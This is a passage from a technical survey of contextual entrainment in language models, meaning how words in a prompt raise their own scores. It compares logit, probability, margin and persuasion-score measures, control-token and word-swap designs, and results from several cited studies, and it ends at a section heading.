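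| Rise in average probability | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0032 |
| Average probability multiplied by | about 6 | about 30 | about 10 |

The related distractor gains the most probability in absolute terms, even though its probability grows by the smallest factor. The same is true in the other four models. Their average distractor probability with context is roughly 4 to 7 times the average without it for related contexts, and at least 10 times for irrelevant and random ones. Niu and colleagues' remark that context typically multiplies a distractor's probability by 10 to 100 therefore fits irrelevant and random contexts better than related ones, at least based on these averages.

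The starting scores explain this. Related distractors are answers of the right kind, and in Llama-3.1-8B they start almost 6 logits above irrelevant ones. A word whose probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 becomes ten times as likely but gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas one that rises from 5 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000 becomes only four times as likely but gains 1.5 points. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

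Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. The change in logits or in the margin shows how much a word's appearance affects the model's scoring. To find which contexts are most likely to produce a wrong answer, the relevant measure is the margin that remains. In all five models this is smallest after a related context, mainly because the distractors in related contexts already scored close to the correct answer.

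*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the same scales in a different setting. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts produce a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda applied it to attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task with known answers. Two of these heads lower the correct answer's score. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a word in the prompt, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. They recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

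Measurements of entrainment have the same problem. If a distractor has a probability of 0.0003, a context can lower it by at most 0.0003 but can raise it by almost 1. Average probabilities therefore tend to hide contexts that lower the distractor's score. Logits have no lower limit, so they are better for testing whether a pull exists on most prompts.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both scales. It likewise reports that logits reveal parts of the model that demote an answer, while probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits lie in different ranges. For example, the correct token's average logit is 16.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.2 in GPT-2 XL, but this difference has no meaning by itself. Within a single run, however, each unit of difference between two tokens' logits always multiplies the odds of one over the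 other by about 2.7. The paper adds that probabilities help distinguish a change specific to the tracked token from a general change across the vocabulary, which matters a good deal for entrainment.

### Rises that the distractor shares with other words

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a context that raised all logits by 4 would give the distractor a logit shift of 4 without changing the model's behaviour. A positive Δ alone can't rule out a uniform shift like this.

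Niu and colleagues' results rule out the possibility that every logit moved by the same amount. After a random word, the distractor's logit rises and the correct token's falls in all five models. The average rank of the distractors for capitals also improves by more than 1,700 places. A smaller general shift, in either direction, could still be mixed in with the token-specific one.

The change in log Z can be roughly estimated for Llama-3.1-8B on capitals. A random word lowers the correct token's average logit by 1.16, from 18.44 to 17.29, but lowers its average probability only from 0.82 to 0.74, a fall of about 0.10 on the log scale. The formula for the log-probability shift then implies that log Z fell by about 1.05. The random word's own logit rose by 5.09, so its log-probability must have risen by roughly 6.1, and the raw shift would understate the gain in this case. The estimate treats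 the log of an average probability as an average log-probability, which is tolerable here only because the model is fairly confident on most capitals. Recording log-probabilities directly would avoid the approximation.

Using log-probabilities instead of logits removes only changes that all tokens share. Suppose a stray word at the start makes the prompt look less like a plain factual sentence. The correct token would lose some of its lead, and thousands of unlikely tokens would gain a little, whether or not they had appeared in the prompt. The distractor would then rise in both logit and log-probability and narrow its gap with the correct token, even if appearing in the prompt gave it no particular boost. After random words, the distractor rises and the correct token falls, which is consistent with some of this happening.

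Control tokens offer a way to find out. The experimenter also tracks several words that are similar to the distractor but don't appear in the prompt, and subtracts their average shift:

specific shift = Δ_distractor − average Δ of the control tokens

If the score for "Promotion" rises by 4 after the word appears in the context, while the scores for "Calculator" and other absent nouns rise by 1, the specific shift is 3. The subtraction removes any change that the control words share with the distractor, including any constant added to all logits, so logits and log-probabilities give the same result.

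The choice of control tokens determines what the subtraction removes. Suitable controls for a random noun are other nouns with similar frequencies and starting scores. The controls for "Asia" before a question about Greece should be other continents, such as "Africa", because subtracting the change for unrelated nouns would not remove a rise common to all continents. The controls must also match the distractor in capitalisation and spacing, since many vocabularies treat "Asia" with and without a preceding space as different tokens.

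Niu and colleagues did track one word absent from the prompt, the true answer that the false context replaces, so "white" could serve as a control for "green" in the sentence about bananas. But when they compare true and false contexts, they report "white" after the true sentence and "green" after the false one, so each word is present in the prompt for which they report it.

### Swapping one word for another

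Control tokens don't remove every effect of adding text. A context also moves each query token to a later position and provides information about the type of document. Even an ideal set of control tokens can't show whether a word's score would rise by the same amount if the word replaced another in a prompt of fixed length.

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on choosing pairs of prompts for activation patching also applies here. An experiment can reveal only how the model handles whatever differs between the two prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation changes the language. Comparing "Promotion" plus a query with the query alone reveals how the model handles an added word, which combines the effect of that word's identity with the other effects of adding a word.

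The alternative is the design of the semantic priming test on BERT, which put a word in front in both runs and changed only which word it was. For entrainment, one can track both words after each of them has appeared. If z_t(c) is the logit of token t after context c, then for two words a and b the swap effect is

S = ½ { [z_a(a) − z_a(b)] + [z_b(b) − z_b(a)] }

Each bracket compares a word's logit when it appeared with its logit when the other word appeared instead. Some invented numbers show what this achieves:

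| Tracked word | No context | After "Promotion" | After "Calculator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Promotion" | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| "Calculator" | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The ordinary logit shift is 4 for both words. But each word also rises by 1 when the other one precedes the query, so a quarter of the shift doesn't depend on which word appeared. The swap effect, which doesn't use the no-context column, is ½(3 + 3) = 3. If "Promotion" also raised every logit in the vocabulary by 2, its ordinary shift would become 6, but the swap effect would still be 3, because the extra 2 is added in the first bracket and subtracted in the second.

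The two words should be of the same kind and have the same number of tokens, so that the query stays in the same position. Zhang and Nanda recommend a similar rule for activation patching, called symmetric token replacement, in which key words are swapped for related ones of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The main alternative in their field was to add random noise to the model's representation of those words. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the one from word replacement, which was hardly visible. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally encounter, and that this affects the results. Removing the context altogether is much less drastic than adding noise, but it can also create part of the effect it is used to measure.

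The swap can be extended to whole sentences, but each way of doing so changes more than the answer. Replacing "Asia" with "Africa" in "Japan is in Asia" keeps the format and length but makes the sentence false, and Niu and colleagues' results suggest that falsehood increases the shift. Replacing the whole statement with "Kenya is in Africa" keeps it true but also changes the subject. If an experimenter ran both versions and found similar swap effects, that would suggest that neither the falsehood nor the change of subject matters much.

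A swap doesn't separate the effect of a word from the effect of its associations. "Promotion" could make itself more likely partly by making the subject of careers more likely. To check, one could measure the score of "Promotion" after a close associate such as "Career". If it rose nearly as much as it does after "Promotion" itself, most of the effect would come from the topic rather than the particular word.

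### How much independent evidence there is

The paired t-tests treat every combination of context and query as an independent observation, but the combinations reuse the same facts. The 24 capitals yield 552 ordered pairs, and each country appears in 46 of them, 23 times in the context and 23 times in the query. If the score for "Ottawa" happens to rise easily, it will do so in all 23 pairs that contain it as a distractor. The evidence is then closer to 24 independent observations than to 552, and a standard error based on 552 would be too small by a factor of nearly 5.

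For landmarks and continents, the cap of 100,000 combinations applies to 947 facts, so each fact takes part in about 211 combinations on average. By the same reasoning, the standard error could be too small by a factor of about 10. The factor may be even larger, because the distractor in a related context is always the name of a continent, and there are at most seven of those. The 100,000 prompts therefore provide much better evidence about how those names behave than about words in general.

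A better analysis would treat facts as the units, for example by repeatedly resampling the facts and recalculating the average each time. Niu and colleagues' breakdown by relation for Llama-3.1-8B allows a cruder version, in which each of the 16 relations counts as one observation. For random words, the 16 average shifts range from 2.46 to 5.67, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 4.5. The distractor's average shift is also positive in every relation for related and irrelevant contexts, so all 48 averages are positive. Some relations overlap, as several concern countries, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. But the reuse of facts does not undermine the finding that distractors' scores rise in this model.

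The ranking of context types is much less certain. Across the 16 relations, the logit shift is on average 0.84 larger for irrelevant contexts than for related ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 1.70. The shift is larger for irrelevant contexts in 11 relations and smaller in 5. Two relations, the inside and outside colours of fruit, account for more than half of the total difference. Their related distractors are colours that already score highly without any context, and they rise by only 1.23 and 0.58 logits. Without these two relations, the average difference falls to 0.39.

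The queries also differ between context types. For landmarks and continents, the correct token's average logit without any context is 17.59 in the related condition but 17.06 and 17.07 in the irrelevant and random ones. Niu and colleagues attribute such small discrepancies to random sampling, but half a logit is a large difference for samples of this size. A more likely reason is that a related context must have a different answer from the query, so queries about the most common continent have fewer eligible partners and make up a smaller share of the related condition than of the other two. A fair comparison would need the same queries, in the same proportions, for each context type.

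## Telling entrainment from correct use of context

Suppose an experimenter applies every control from the previous section, and the score of "Promotion" still rises when "Promotion" appears before the query. The earlier mention caused the rise, but the rise isn't necessarily a mistake, because a good reader's expectations also change with what the text has already mentioned.

### Why a raised distractor looks like a mistake

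The case for calling entrainment an error rests on three premises:

- The distractor has no bearing on the query.
- A competent reader wouldn't change the answer after seeing the distractor.
- The distractor's score rose because the distractor appeared in the context.

If all three hold, something that should have had no effect on the model's output seems to have affected it. Niu and colleagues make a similar argument when they write that "no linguistic or factual factors can plausibly account for" the rise of random tokens.

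"No bearing on the query" is a fair description of "Promotion" before a question about mangoes, but less so of "On the inside, bananas are white", which signals that the answer should be a colour. Even a word that is irrelevant to the question can help predict the next word, because a language model estimates how a document will continue, and headings, glossary entries and quiz answers all contain words that the text after them repeats.

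A competent reader's answer would indeed stay the same, but so does the model's, usually. The evidence is a change in the model's scores, and the human counterpart of a score is the odds a reader would give. A reader who put the odds against "Promotion" as the next word at a million to one might lower them to ten thousand to one after seeing it on the page, and would still answer "orange".

The easiest premise to test is the causal one, that a word's appearance in the prompt raised its score, because this can be checked by swapping the word for another. But a word's appearance can also raise its score when the model is using context correctly. The argument therefore also requires that the score rose by more than the word's appearance warranted, and checking this requires an estimate of how large a rise was warranted.

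### How often words recur in real text

Words that appear once in a document tend to appear again. Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this in Associated Press newswire stories. He cut each story in half and counted how often a word appeared in the second half, both across all stories and in only those whose first half contained it. The figures below are for 1990.

| Word | In the second half of any story | When the first half contained it | Ratio |
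|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 90 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 37 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 23 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3 |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 3 |

If mentions were independent, a name that appears in a story with probability p would appear twice with probability about p². For Noriega, the ruler of Panama, p was about 0.006, so p² would be 0.000036. The actual chance of two mentions was about 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is 125 times as high. This tendency to recur is therefore a linguistic factor that could raise the score of a random token.

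These percentages give the chance that a word appears anywhere in the second half of a story, which has hundreds of positions, so they are not next-word probabilities. Their ratio is a better guide to how next-word probabilities change. If stories that use "hostages" in their second half use it about equally often whether or not it appeared earlier, its average probability at each position there also rises about 37-fold, a gain of 3.6 in log-probability. That is close to the logit shifts of about 4 in Niu and colleagues' experiments. But most of the repeats presumably come where the sentence calls for such a noun, so this average over all positions doesn't tell us what to expect immediately after "They are".

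Church also found, more surprisingly, that the chance of a second mention hardly depends on how common the word is. A first mention should therefore raise a rare word's probability by a larger factor, since that probability starts lower and ends up at a similar level. The distractors in Llama-3.1-8B behave somewhat like this. Across the 16 relations in Niu and colleagues' detailed results for related contexts, the distractor's starting logit and its logit shift have a correlation of −0.75, or −0.57 without the two relations about fruit colours. This is weak support because the shift is the final logit minus the starting logit, which automatically produces some negative correlation.

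### A justified boost, worked through

Speech recognition researchers used word recurrence long before transformers existed. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, described a model with a cache, a store of recently used words that tracks short-term patterns of use. In its simplest form, such a model mixes two estimates:

P(w) = λ · P_cache(w) + (1 − λ) · P_general(w)

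P_cache(w) is the share of words in the cache that are w, P_general(w) comes from a large body of text, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The earlier paper *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (Kuhn) tried several values of the weight λ on a corpus of British English, with a separate cache of up to 200 words for each part of speech. At λ = 0.2, the nouns that came next received on average 2.3 times the probability that the model without a cache gave them. At λ = 0.5 the factor was 2.0, and at λ = 0.9 the predictions were worse than with no cache.

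The average of 2.3 hides a much larger boost for the words that recurred. Only 25.8% of the nouns were in the cache when they came up. For the rest, the mixture simply multiplied the probability by 0.8. For the geometric mean to come out at 2.3, the nouns in the cache must have gained a factor of about 48, or 3.9 in log-probability. The same calculation gives a factor of about 14 for prepositions, which fits Church's finding that words with more content recur more strongly. So a boost as large as a typical entrainment shift can make a language model *better* at predicting ordinary English. (Nouns that did recur had often appeared several times already, so a single mention would earn less.)

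Now apply the mixture to the prompt "Promotion What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". It has ten words, and "Promotion" is one of them, so P_cache is 0.1. Across Niu and colleagues' random contexts, the distractor's average probability in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.00034 without the context. With λ = 0.2, the mixture would raise it to

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.00034 ≈ 0.0203

The general term is the same in both prompts, because the query alone also fills a cache, but without "Promotion" in it. The model's actual average with the random word was 0.0035, about a sixth of what the mixture gives. A weight of λ ≈ 0.03 would reproduce that average.

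A typical prompt requires an even smaller weight. Going by average logits, the distractor's probability rises from roughly 1 in 2 million to roughly 1 in 12,000, which takes a λ of less than 0.001. The model's estimate would be right if the stray word were the next word in one of every 12,000 documents that begin like the prompt. Nobody in this literature has measured that rate, but it doesn't seem absurdly high for text that contains headings and word lists.

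Recurrence could thus account for the whole rise in the distractor's score, but not for the fall in the correct token's score after a random word. The correct token, "orange", is in neither cache, so the mixture leaves its probability unchanged. A cache also works the same way whether a statement is true or false, so the stronger pull of false statements needs another explanation.

### When a good predictor should ignore the past

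Church also found that a predictor that expected words from the first half of a story to return in the second did badly when the subject changed halfway. This happened in articles summarising the day's news, and in a few cases where the marker between two unrelated AP stories had been lost in transmission, so that they ran together as one.

"The capital of Canada is Ottawa. What color are mangoes on the inside?" looks like two documents run together, so a good predictor should give "Ottawa" a lower probability than it would in a continuous text. Llama-3.1-8B seems to do something like this. If prompts are 15 words long, as in the examples about Canada and bananas, the distractor makes up a fifteenth of the cache. The average rise in its probability then implies a cache weight λ of about 0.04 for irrelevant contexts and about 0.3 for related ones. These estimates are rough, since a few prompts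 dominate the average probabilities and related contexts also encourage induction copying. Correct use of context would still predict a higher weight for related contexts, whereas the logit shift in the same model is larger for irrelevant ones.

Entrainment can also be compared with how word recurrence changes over distance. In *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, Clarkson and Robinson improved on a standard model by letting the boost for a recent word fade exponentially as the text goes on. If entrainment reflects learned recurrence, it should also fade with distance, at about the rate at which words actually stop recurring. In Kassner and Schütze's tests on BERT, a misleading word kept about two thirds of its effect after twenty neutral sentences. The effect faded somewhat, but this result doesn't show whether it faded at the same rate as recurrence.

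The most direct test would measure calibration. An experimenter could collect real passages in which an isolated word precedes an unrelated question, count how often that word fills the answer slot, and compare this frequency with the probability the model assigns to it. If the model's probability were higher, the difference would be an error by the standard of text prediction.

That may be the wrong standard for a model that people use to answer questions, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Once a random word has appeared in the prompt, its average probability is about 0.0035 in both this model and the base model. But it starts ten times lower in the instruct model, so it rises 100-fold rather than 10-fold. The tendency of words to recur in newspapers is a weak justification for that rise in a model meant to answer questions such as what colour mangoes are. However, Niu and colleagues gave both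 models the same bare, unfinished text, which looks more like a document to continue than a question from a user.

### Reading the two shifts together

The distractor's shift gains a good deal of meaning when one reads it alongside the correct token's. There are four combinations of signs.

| Distractor | Correct token | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The context made clear what kind of answer fits, so several answers of that kind rose |
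| Up | Down | The context pulled the model toward the distractor, or made it less sure of the answer, or gave it a claim that it accepted |
| Down | Up | The model used the context to favour the right answer or rule out the wrong one |
| Down | Down | The model reads the query differently, and some third token has gained |

In Llama-3.1-8B, random words raise the distractor's logit and lower the correct token's in all 16 relations. Irrelevant contexts do the same in 14 relations and raise both logits in the other two. Related contexts raise both logits in 10 relations and only the distractor's in 6. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues report any average in which the distractor's logit falls.

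The "up, down" combination best fits entrainment as a harmful pull. But a model that defers to a false answer in the prompt also produces this combination, so it is evidence of error only when the context contains no answer to the query.

An "up, up" result is what we would expect when a model uses a hint correctly, as in the example about the language of Argentina. It doesn't rule out entrainment, because correct use of the hint and entrainment may both have raised the distractor. Only control tokens can separate the two effects.

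Raw logits can also give the wrong sign. When a random word precedes a question about the inside colour of a fruit, the correct token's average logit falls by 0.99 while its average probability rises from 0.12 to 0.14. Taking the sign from log-probabilities, or from shifts measured against control tokens, is therefore safer.

Kukreja and colleagues treat a model as susceptible to misinformation when the distractor's logit rises and the correct token's logit falls. By that rule, none of the seven Cerebras-GPT models they tested (open models from the chip company Cerebras) is susceptible on average, because the correct token's logit rose in all of them after a same-subject false context. Yet in the smallest model, the distractor's logit rose by 9.69 and the correct token's by 3.20, so the correct token went from 0.97 logits above the distractor to 5.53 below it.

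### The change in margin

The change in margin, Kukreja and colleagues' relative advantage, solves that problem. It is the difference between the two shifts:

Δ_correct − Δ_distractor = margin with context − margin without context

The measure is negative when the context helps the distractor more than the correct token. If a hint favours all answers of the right kind equally, its effect cancels out. The results for the largest Cerebras-GPT model, which has 13 billion parameters, change considerably under this measure.

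| Context | Distractor's shift | Correct token's shift | Change in margin | Margin that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +3.90 | +3.34 | −0.55 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | +4.61 | +0.17 | −4.44 | 5.96 |
| Random | +1.97 | −0.21 | −2.18 | 8.24 |
| Same-subject false | +2.30 | +1.23 | −1.07 | 1.03 |

Related contexts raise the distractor about twice as much as random words do. But random words reduce the margin between the right answer and the distractor four times as much, because a related context raises the right answer almost as much as the wrong one. Most of the related distractor's rise therefore seems to come from the model using the context as a hint about the kind of answer, which raises both words. An irrelevant context gives the right answer no such help, and nearly all of the distractor's rise is subtracted from the margin.

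The change in margin distinguishes help from harm, but it can't be used to tell whether a rise was justified. In the cache model, a warranted boost of 4 for "Promotion" leaves "orange" unchanged and lowers the margin by 4. A sensible predictor would therefore get a negative relative advantage on this test, and only a model that gave no boost to words already in the prompt could score zero.

A fall in the margin after a false answer to the query is as ambiguous as the signs are. The margin also compares only two tokens, so it misses cases where a third token scores higher than both.

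In Kukreja and colleagues' results for the Pythia models, the second family they tested, the relative advantage column doesn't equal the difference between the two shifts printed beside it, which matters for anyone reusing the figures. After same-subject false contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model has shifts of +3.34 for the correct token and +2.06 for the distractor. The difference is +1.28, but the column gives −0.77. The signs also disagree for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. In the Cerebras-GPT results, the columns agree to within rounding.

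### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

All the measures so far require the experimenter to choose which tokens to track. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead measure how much a context changes the whole distribution over answers. Their persuasion score for a context c and a query q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

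where the sum runs over all possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions with and without that particular context. It is zero if the context changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

A persuasion score measures how much a model's probabilities change, but not whether they become more accurate. In the toy vocabulary of three continents, the probability of "Asia" rose from 0.11 to 0.72 and that of "Europe" fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The terms of the sum are 1.33 for "Asia", −0.31 for "Europe" and −0.02 for "Africa", so the score is about 1.0 nat. If the question had been about Japan, the same change would have been an improvement, and the score would still have been about 1.0 nat.

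The susceptibility score averages persuasion over contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so χ is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A χ of zero means no context makes any difference.

The second equality holds only if p(a | q) is the average of the model's answers over all the contexts. Du and colleagues define it that way. If one uses the model's answers to the query alone as the baseline instead, the average picks up an extra term:

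average ψ = χ + KL(average answer over contexts ‖ answer with no context)

The extra term captures the effects that all contexts share, such as making the prompt longer. Averaging over contexts therefore helps control for these effects across a whole distribution, roughly as swapping words does for a single token.

The main drawback of persuasion scores for measuring entrainment is that they give little weight to improbable words. When a random distractor's probability rises from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 12,000, the change adds less than 0.001 nats to the score, although the distractor's logit has risen a lot. Persuasion scores are useful for judging whether a context matters to the answer, but they would miss most of what Niu and colleagues found.

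Du and colleagues used the score to compare relevant with irrelevant contexts. They took 122 relations from YAGO, a large database of facts, and wrote 600 context sentences for each, counting a context as relevant if it named the subject of the query. Across six Pythia models, relevant contexts were significantly more persuasive for 95% to 100% of open questions and for 83% to 100% of yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. So these models do not respond to all text in the prompt alike, but part of the difference may come from induction copying, because a context that names the subject also repeats a word of the query just before the answer.

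They also compared 50 real subjects per relation with 50 made-up ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the made-up subjects had significantly higher susceptibility for 73 of the 122 open questions. This could reflect correct use of context, since a reader should rely more on the text when they know nothing about the subject, but it could also reflect distractibility. Each subject appears in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so unless a relevant context is about 100 times as persuasive as an irrelevant one, most of the susceptibility score comes from contexts that don't mention the subject. Calculating susceptibility separately for relevant and irrelevant contexts would distinguish the two explanations. A model that used context correctly would have high susceptibility to relevant contexts for made-up subjects, and low susceptibility to irrelevant contexts for every subject.

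Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add the missing direction. Their targeted persuasion score asks how much closer a context brings the model to a target that the experimenter chooses:

TPS = W(answers without context, target) − W(answers with context, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. The experimenter sets the costs, so that for a film rating out of 9, say, an answer of 7 can count as closer to 9 than an answer of 3 does. In the basic version, the target is one answer and moving probability to it from any other costs 1. The distance is then 1 minus the target's probability, and the score reduces to

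p(target | c, q) − p(target | q)

This is the plain change in probability, and it likewise tends to overlook unlikely words. The more general version is useful when some wrong answers are worse than others.

### Contexts that do contain the answer

Neither Niu and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues tested a context that contains the right answer to the query. Their results therefore can't distinguish a model that raises every word in the prompt by 4 logits, relevant or not, from one that raises a word by 4 when it is irrelevant and by 12 when it answers the question. The second model uses context well but is still slightly affected by irrelevant words. Telling the two apart requires a positive control, a context that the model *should* use.

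One can again keep the answer and change only the subject, this time with made-up subjects, for which the model has no stored answer that could conflict with the text. Take the query "Velland's seat of government is the city of" and two possible contexts, "The capital of Velland is Orsk." and "The capital of Torria is Orsk." If Δ is the log-probability shift of "Orsk" (or of its first token), then

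selectivity = Δ(context about Velland) − Δ(context about Torria)

"Orsk" appears once in each prompt, in a sentence of the same form, so comparing the two prompts largely cancels the effect of the word merely appearing, along with any justified expectation that words recur. The remaining difference mostly reflects the model's use of what the sentence states. Some induction copying could still contribute, because "Velland" appears twice in one prompt and once in the other.

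The shift after the sentence about Torria is then an upper limit on the error, since part of it may be a warranted expectation. Reporting this shift next to the selectivity would show whether a model with a large distractor shift is poor at separating relevant from irrelevant context or just responds strongly to all context. It would also expose changes to the model that bring both numbers to zero, which remove its ability to use relevant context along with its distraction.

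One of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments tests whether a model uses relevant context that doesn't contain the answer. For example, a query lists four definitions of "run", labelled X, Y, Z and T, and asks which one is suitable. The context is a sentence such as "She runs a successful company with over twenty employees." The label of the right definition doesn't appear in that sentence, so the model can't find it by copying from the context. Across 100 words with four senses each, the context moved the model significantly toward the intended sense in 92.25% of the 400 cases, and consistently away from the other senses.

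Negation gives an even sharper test, because understanding a sentence and copying from it should have opposite effects on the word it denies. After "The capital of Germany is not Munich", a model that understands the sentence should lower its score for "Munich" as the capital of Germany, whereas a pull toward any word in the prompt would raise it. Du and colleagues included such denials among their 600 contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the denials were significantly more or less persuasive than the corresponding assertions for 74% of open questions, with no consistent direction. But a denial could get the same high persuasion score whether the model ruled out the named answer or adopted it. Tracking the model's score for the denied word would show which happened.

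## Measuring whole sentences instead of single tokens

Most of the measures so far score one token at the position where the answer would begin. A model that answers freely writes whole sentences, and a small pull on each token could add up. In June 2026, Liu and Chu therefore tested whether a sentence in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce that sentence in its response. They also wanted to cover more models and other material than Niu and colleagues had, although they wrongly describe that study, which tested five models, as limited to Llama-3.1-8B.

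### One formula, two names

To score a response, an experimenter feeds it to the model one token at a time and records the probability the model gives each token, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Liu and Chu average the log-probabilities over the response and subtract the same average without the context. For a response r with L tokens, a context c and a query q, the score is

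S(r) = (1/L) Σ_i [ log p(r_i | c, q, r_<i) − log p(r_i | q, r_<i) ]

where r_<i stands for the response tokens before position i. If the response is the context sentence itself, S is its sentence-level contextual entrainment. For any other response, Liu and Chu call the same difference "distraction". Their term is neutral about harm, so a correct answer that becomes more likely also has a positive distraction score.

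Dividing by L stops long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens. But it gives every token the same weight, so "of" counts as much as the word that answers the question. The shifts below are invented examples for the context "Tokyo is part of France." and the query "Which country is Tokyo in?"

| Token | Response "Tokyo is part of France." | Response "Tokyo is part of Japan." |
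|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| is | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| part | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| of | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| France / Japan | +5.0 | −1.0 |
| . | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Mean, S | +2.0 | +1.0 |

The first four shifts must be the same in both columns because the two responses are identical up to that point. The correct sentence scores +1.0 even though "Japan" has lost almost two thirds of its probability, and all of the gain comes from wording the two sentences share.

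Liu and Chu report that true and false statements raise each other's probability, and they find it counterintuitive that a false statement makes a correct response more likely. The statements' shared wording would explain at least part of this effect. One has to measure the probability of the answer word separately to find out whether the context made the model favour the right answer.

### Facts, opinions and six models

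Liu and Chu ran the main test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

The factual items are the LRE questions described earlier. The opinion items come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about social and political values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had already filtered these items to compare models' opinions with those of the survey's respondents. Each item has one statement that supports a position and one that opposes it, and either can serve as the context.

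Liu and Chu scored fixed sentences and also let the models answer freely. The table gives the percentage of factual questions each model answered correctly. In the "own answer" condition, the context is the model's response to the same question when asked without context. The last column gives each model's sentence-level entrainment, averaged over the 16 relations.

| Model | No context | True, other subject | False, same subject | Own answer | Entrainment |
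|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 2.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 75.4 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 2.14 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 69.0 | 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 | 82.8 | 1.48 |
| Average | 74.1 | 55.9 | 46.5 | 69.8 | 2.02 |

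If the logarithms are natural, an entrainment of 2.02 means that the context makes each token of the sentence about 7.5 times as probable on average (geometric mean). These factors multiply, so a six-token sentence becomes about 180,000 times as probable. It may still be an unlikely response, since most particular sentences start out extremely improbable.

Average accuracy falls by 18.2 points after a true statement about another subject and by 27.6 after a false statement about the subject of the question. The largest fall is in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.4% to 22.4% after a false statement. This fall is hard to interpret as distraction, because a model that repeats an answer from the prompt may be doing what its user wants. The fall after true statements is better evidence of a harmful pull, because "France" does not answer the question if the prompt mentioned it only in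 connection with Paris.

Liu and Chu also say that accuracy falls when the context is the model's own earlier answer. It falls on average, but only because the instruction-tuned Gemma loses 27.6 points. Accuracy rises slightly in four of the six models, and the five models other than Gemma gain 0.4 points on average.

### What instruction tuning changes

Averaged over the three kinds of context, the loss of accuracy is 40% to 70% smaller in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models. Tuning reduces the average loss after a true statement about another subject by almost 90%, from 32.3 points to 4.1, but it reduces the loss after a false statement about the same subject by only a little over half, from 38.0 points to 17.3. Most of the remaining loss occurs where the context supplies an answer, which is where following the context is easiest to defend.

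Tuning hardly changes entrainment itself, which averages 2.07 in the base models and 1.98 in the tuned ones, and is marginally higher after tuning in Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions of a model can therefore have nearly the same sentence-level entrainment but very different losses of accuracy, so the score is a poor guide to whether a model will answer wrongly. This is probably because the tuned models are much more likely to answer the question than to repeat the context, and a sevenfold increase per token isn't enough to change that.

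### Gemma's collapse after a true statement

In five of the six models, a false statement about the subject of the question lowers accuracy more than a true statement about something else does. The base version of Gemma-2-9B is the exception. Its accuracy falls from 57.0% to 29.3% after the false statement and to 7.6% after the true one.

This wasn't a fluke of one run. In the unmasked runs that served as a baseline for Liu and Chu's experiments on switching off attention heads, the same model went from 61.5% to 7.8% with a true statement. (The figures for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B were less stable. It lost 34.7 points in the main test and 19.6 in the other.)

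A strong pull toward words in the prompt is an unconvincing explanation. Gemma's entrainment is only slightly higher than that of its tuned version, yet the tuned version loses just 6.6 points. And if the model were just picking up the wrong answer from the context, a false statement about the right subject should be at least as harmful, since it contains a wrong answer that is presented as correct.

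The model may instead have stopped answering the question. A base model continues documents, and a fact about one thing followed by a question about another could look like the start of a quiz or a list, which would naturally continue with another question or fact. A statement about the same subject would make an answer a more natural continuation. The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Testing it would require sorting the wrong responses into those that repeat the distractor, those that give some other wrong answer and those that give no answer.

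Gemma's base version also accounts for 8.2 of the 18.2 points by which average accuracy falls after a true statement. Without it, the average fall for the other five models is 12.0 points. The average fall after a false statement is 27.6 points with or without it.

### Changes of opinion

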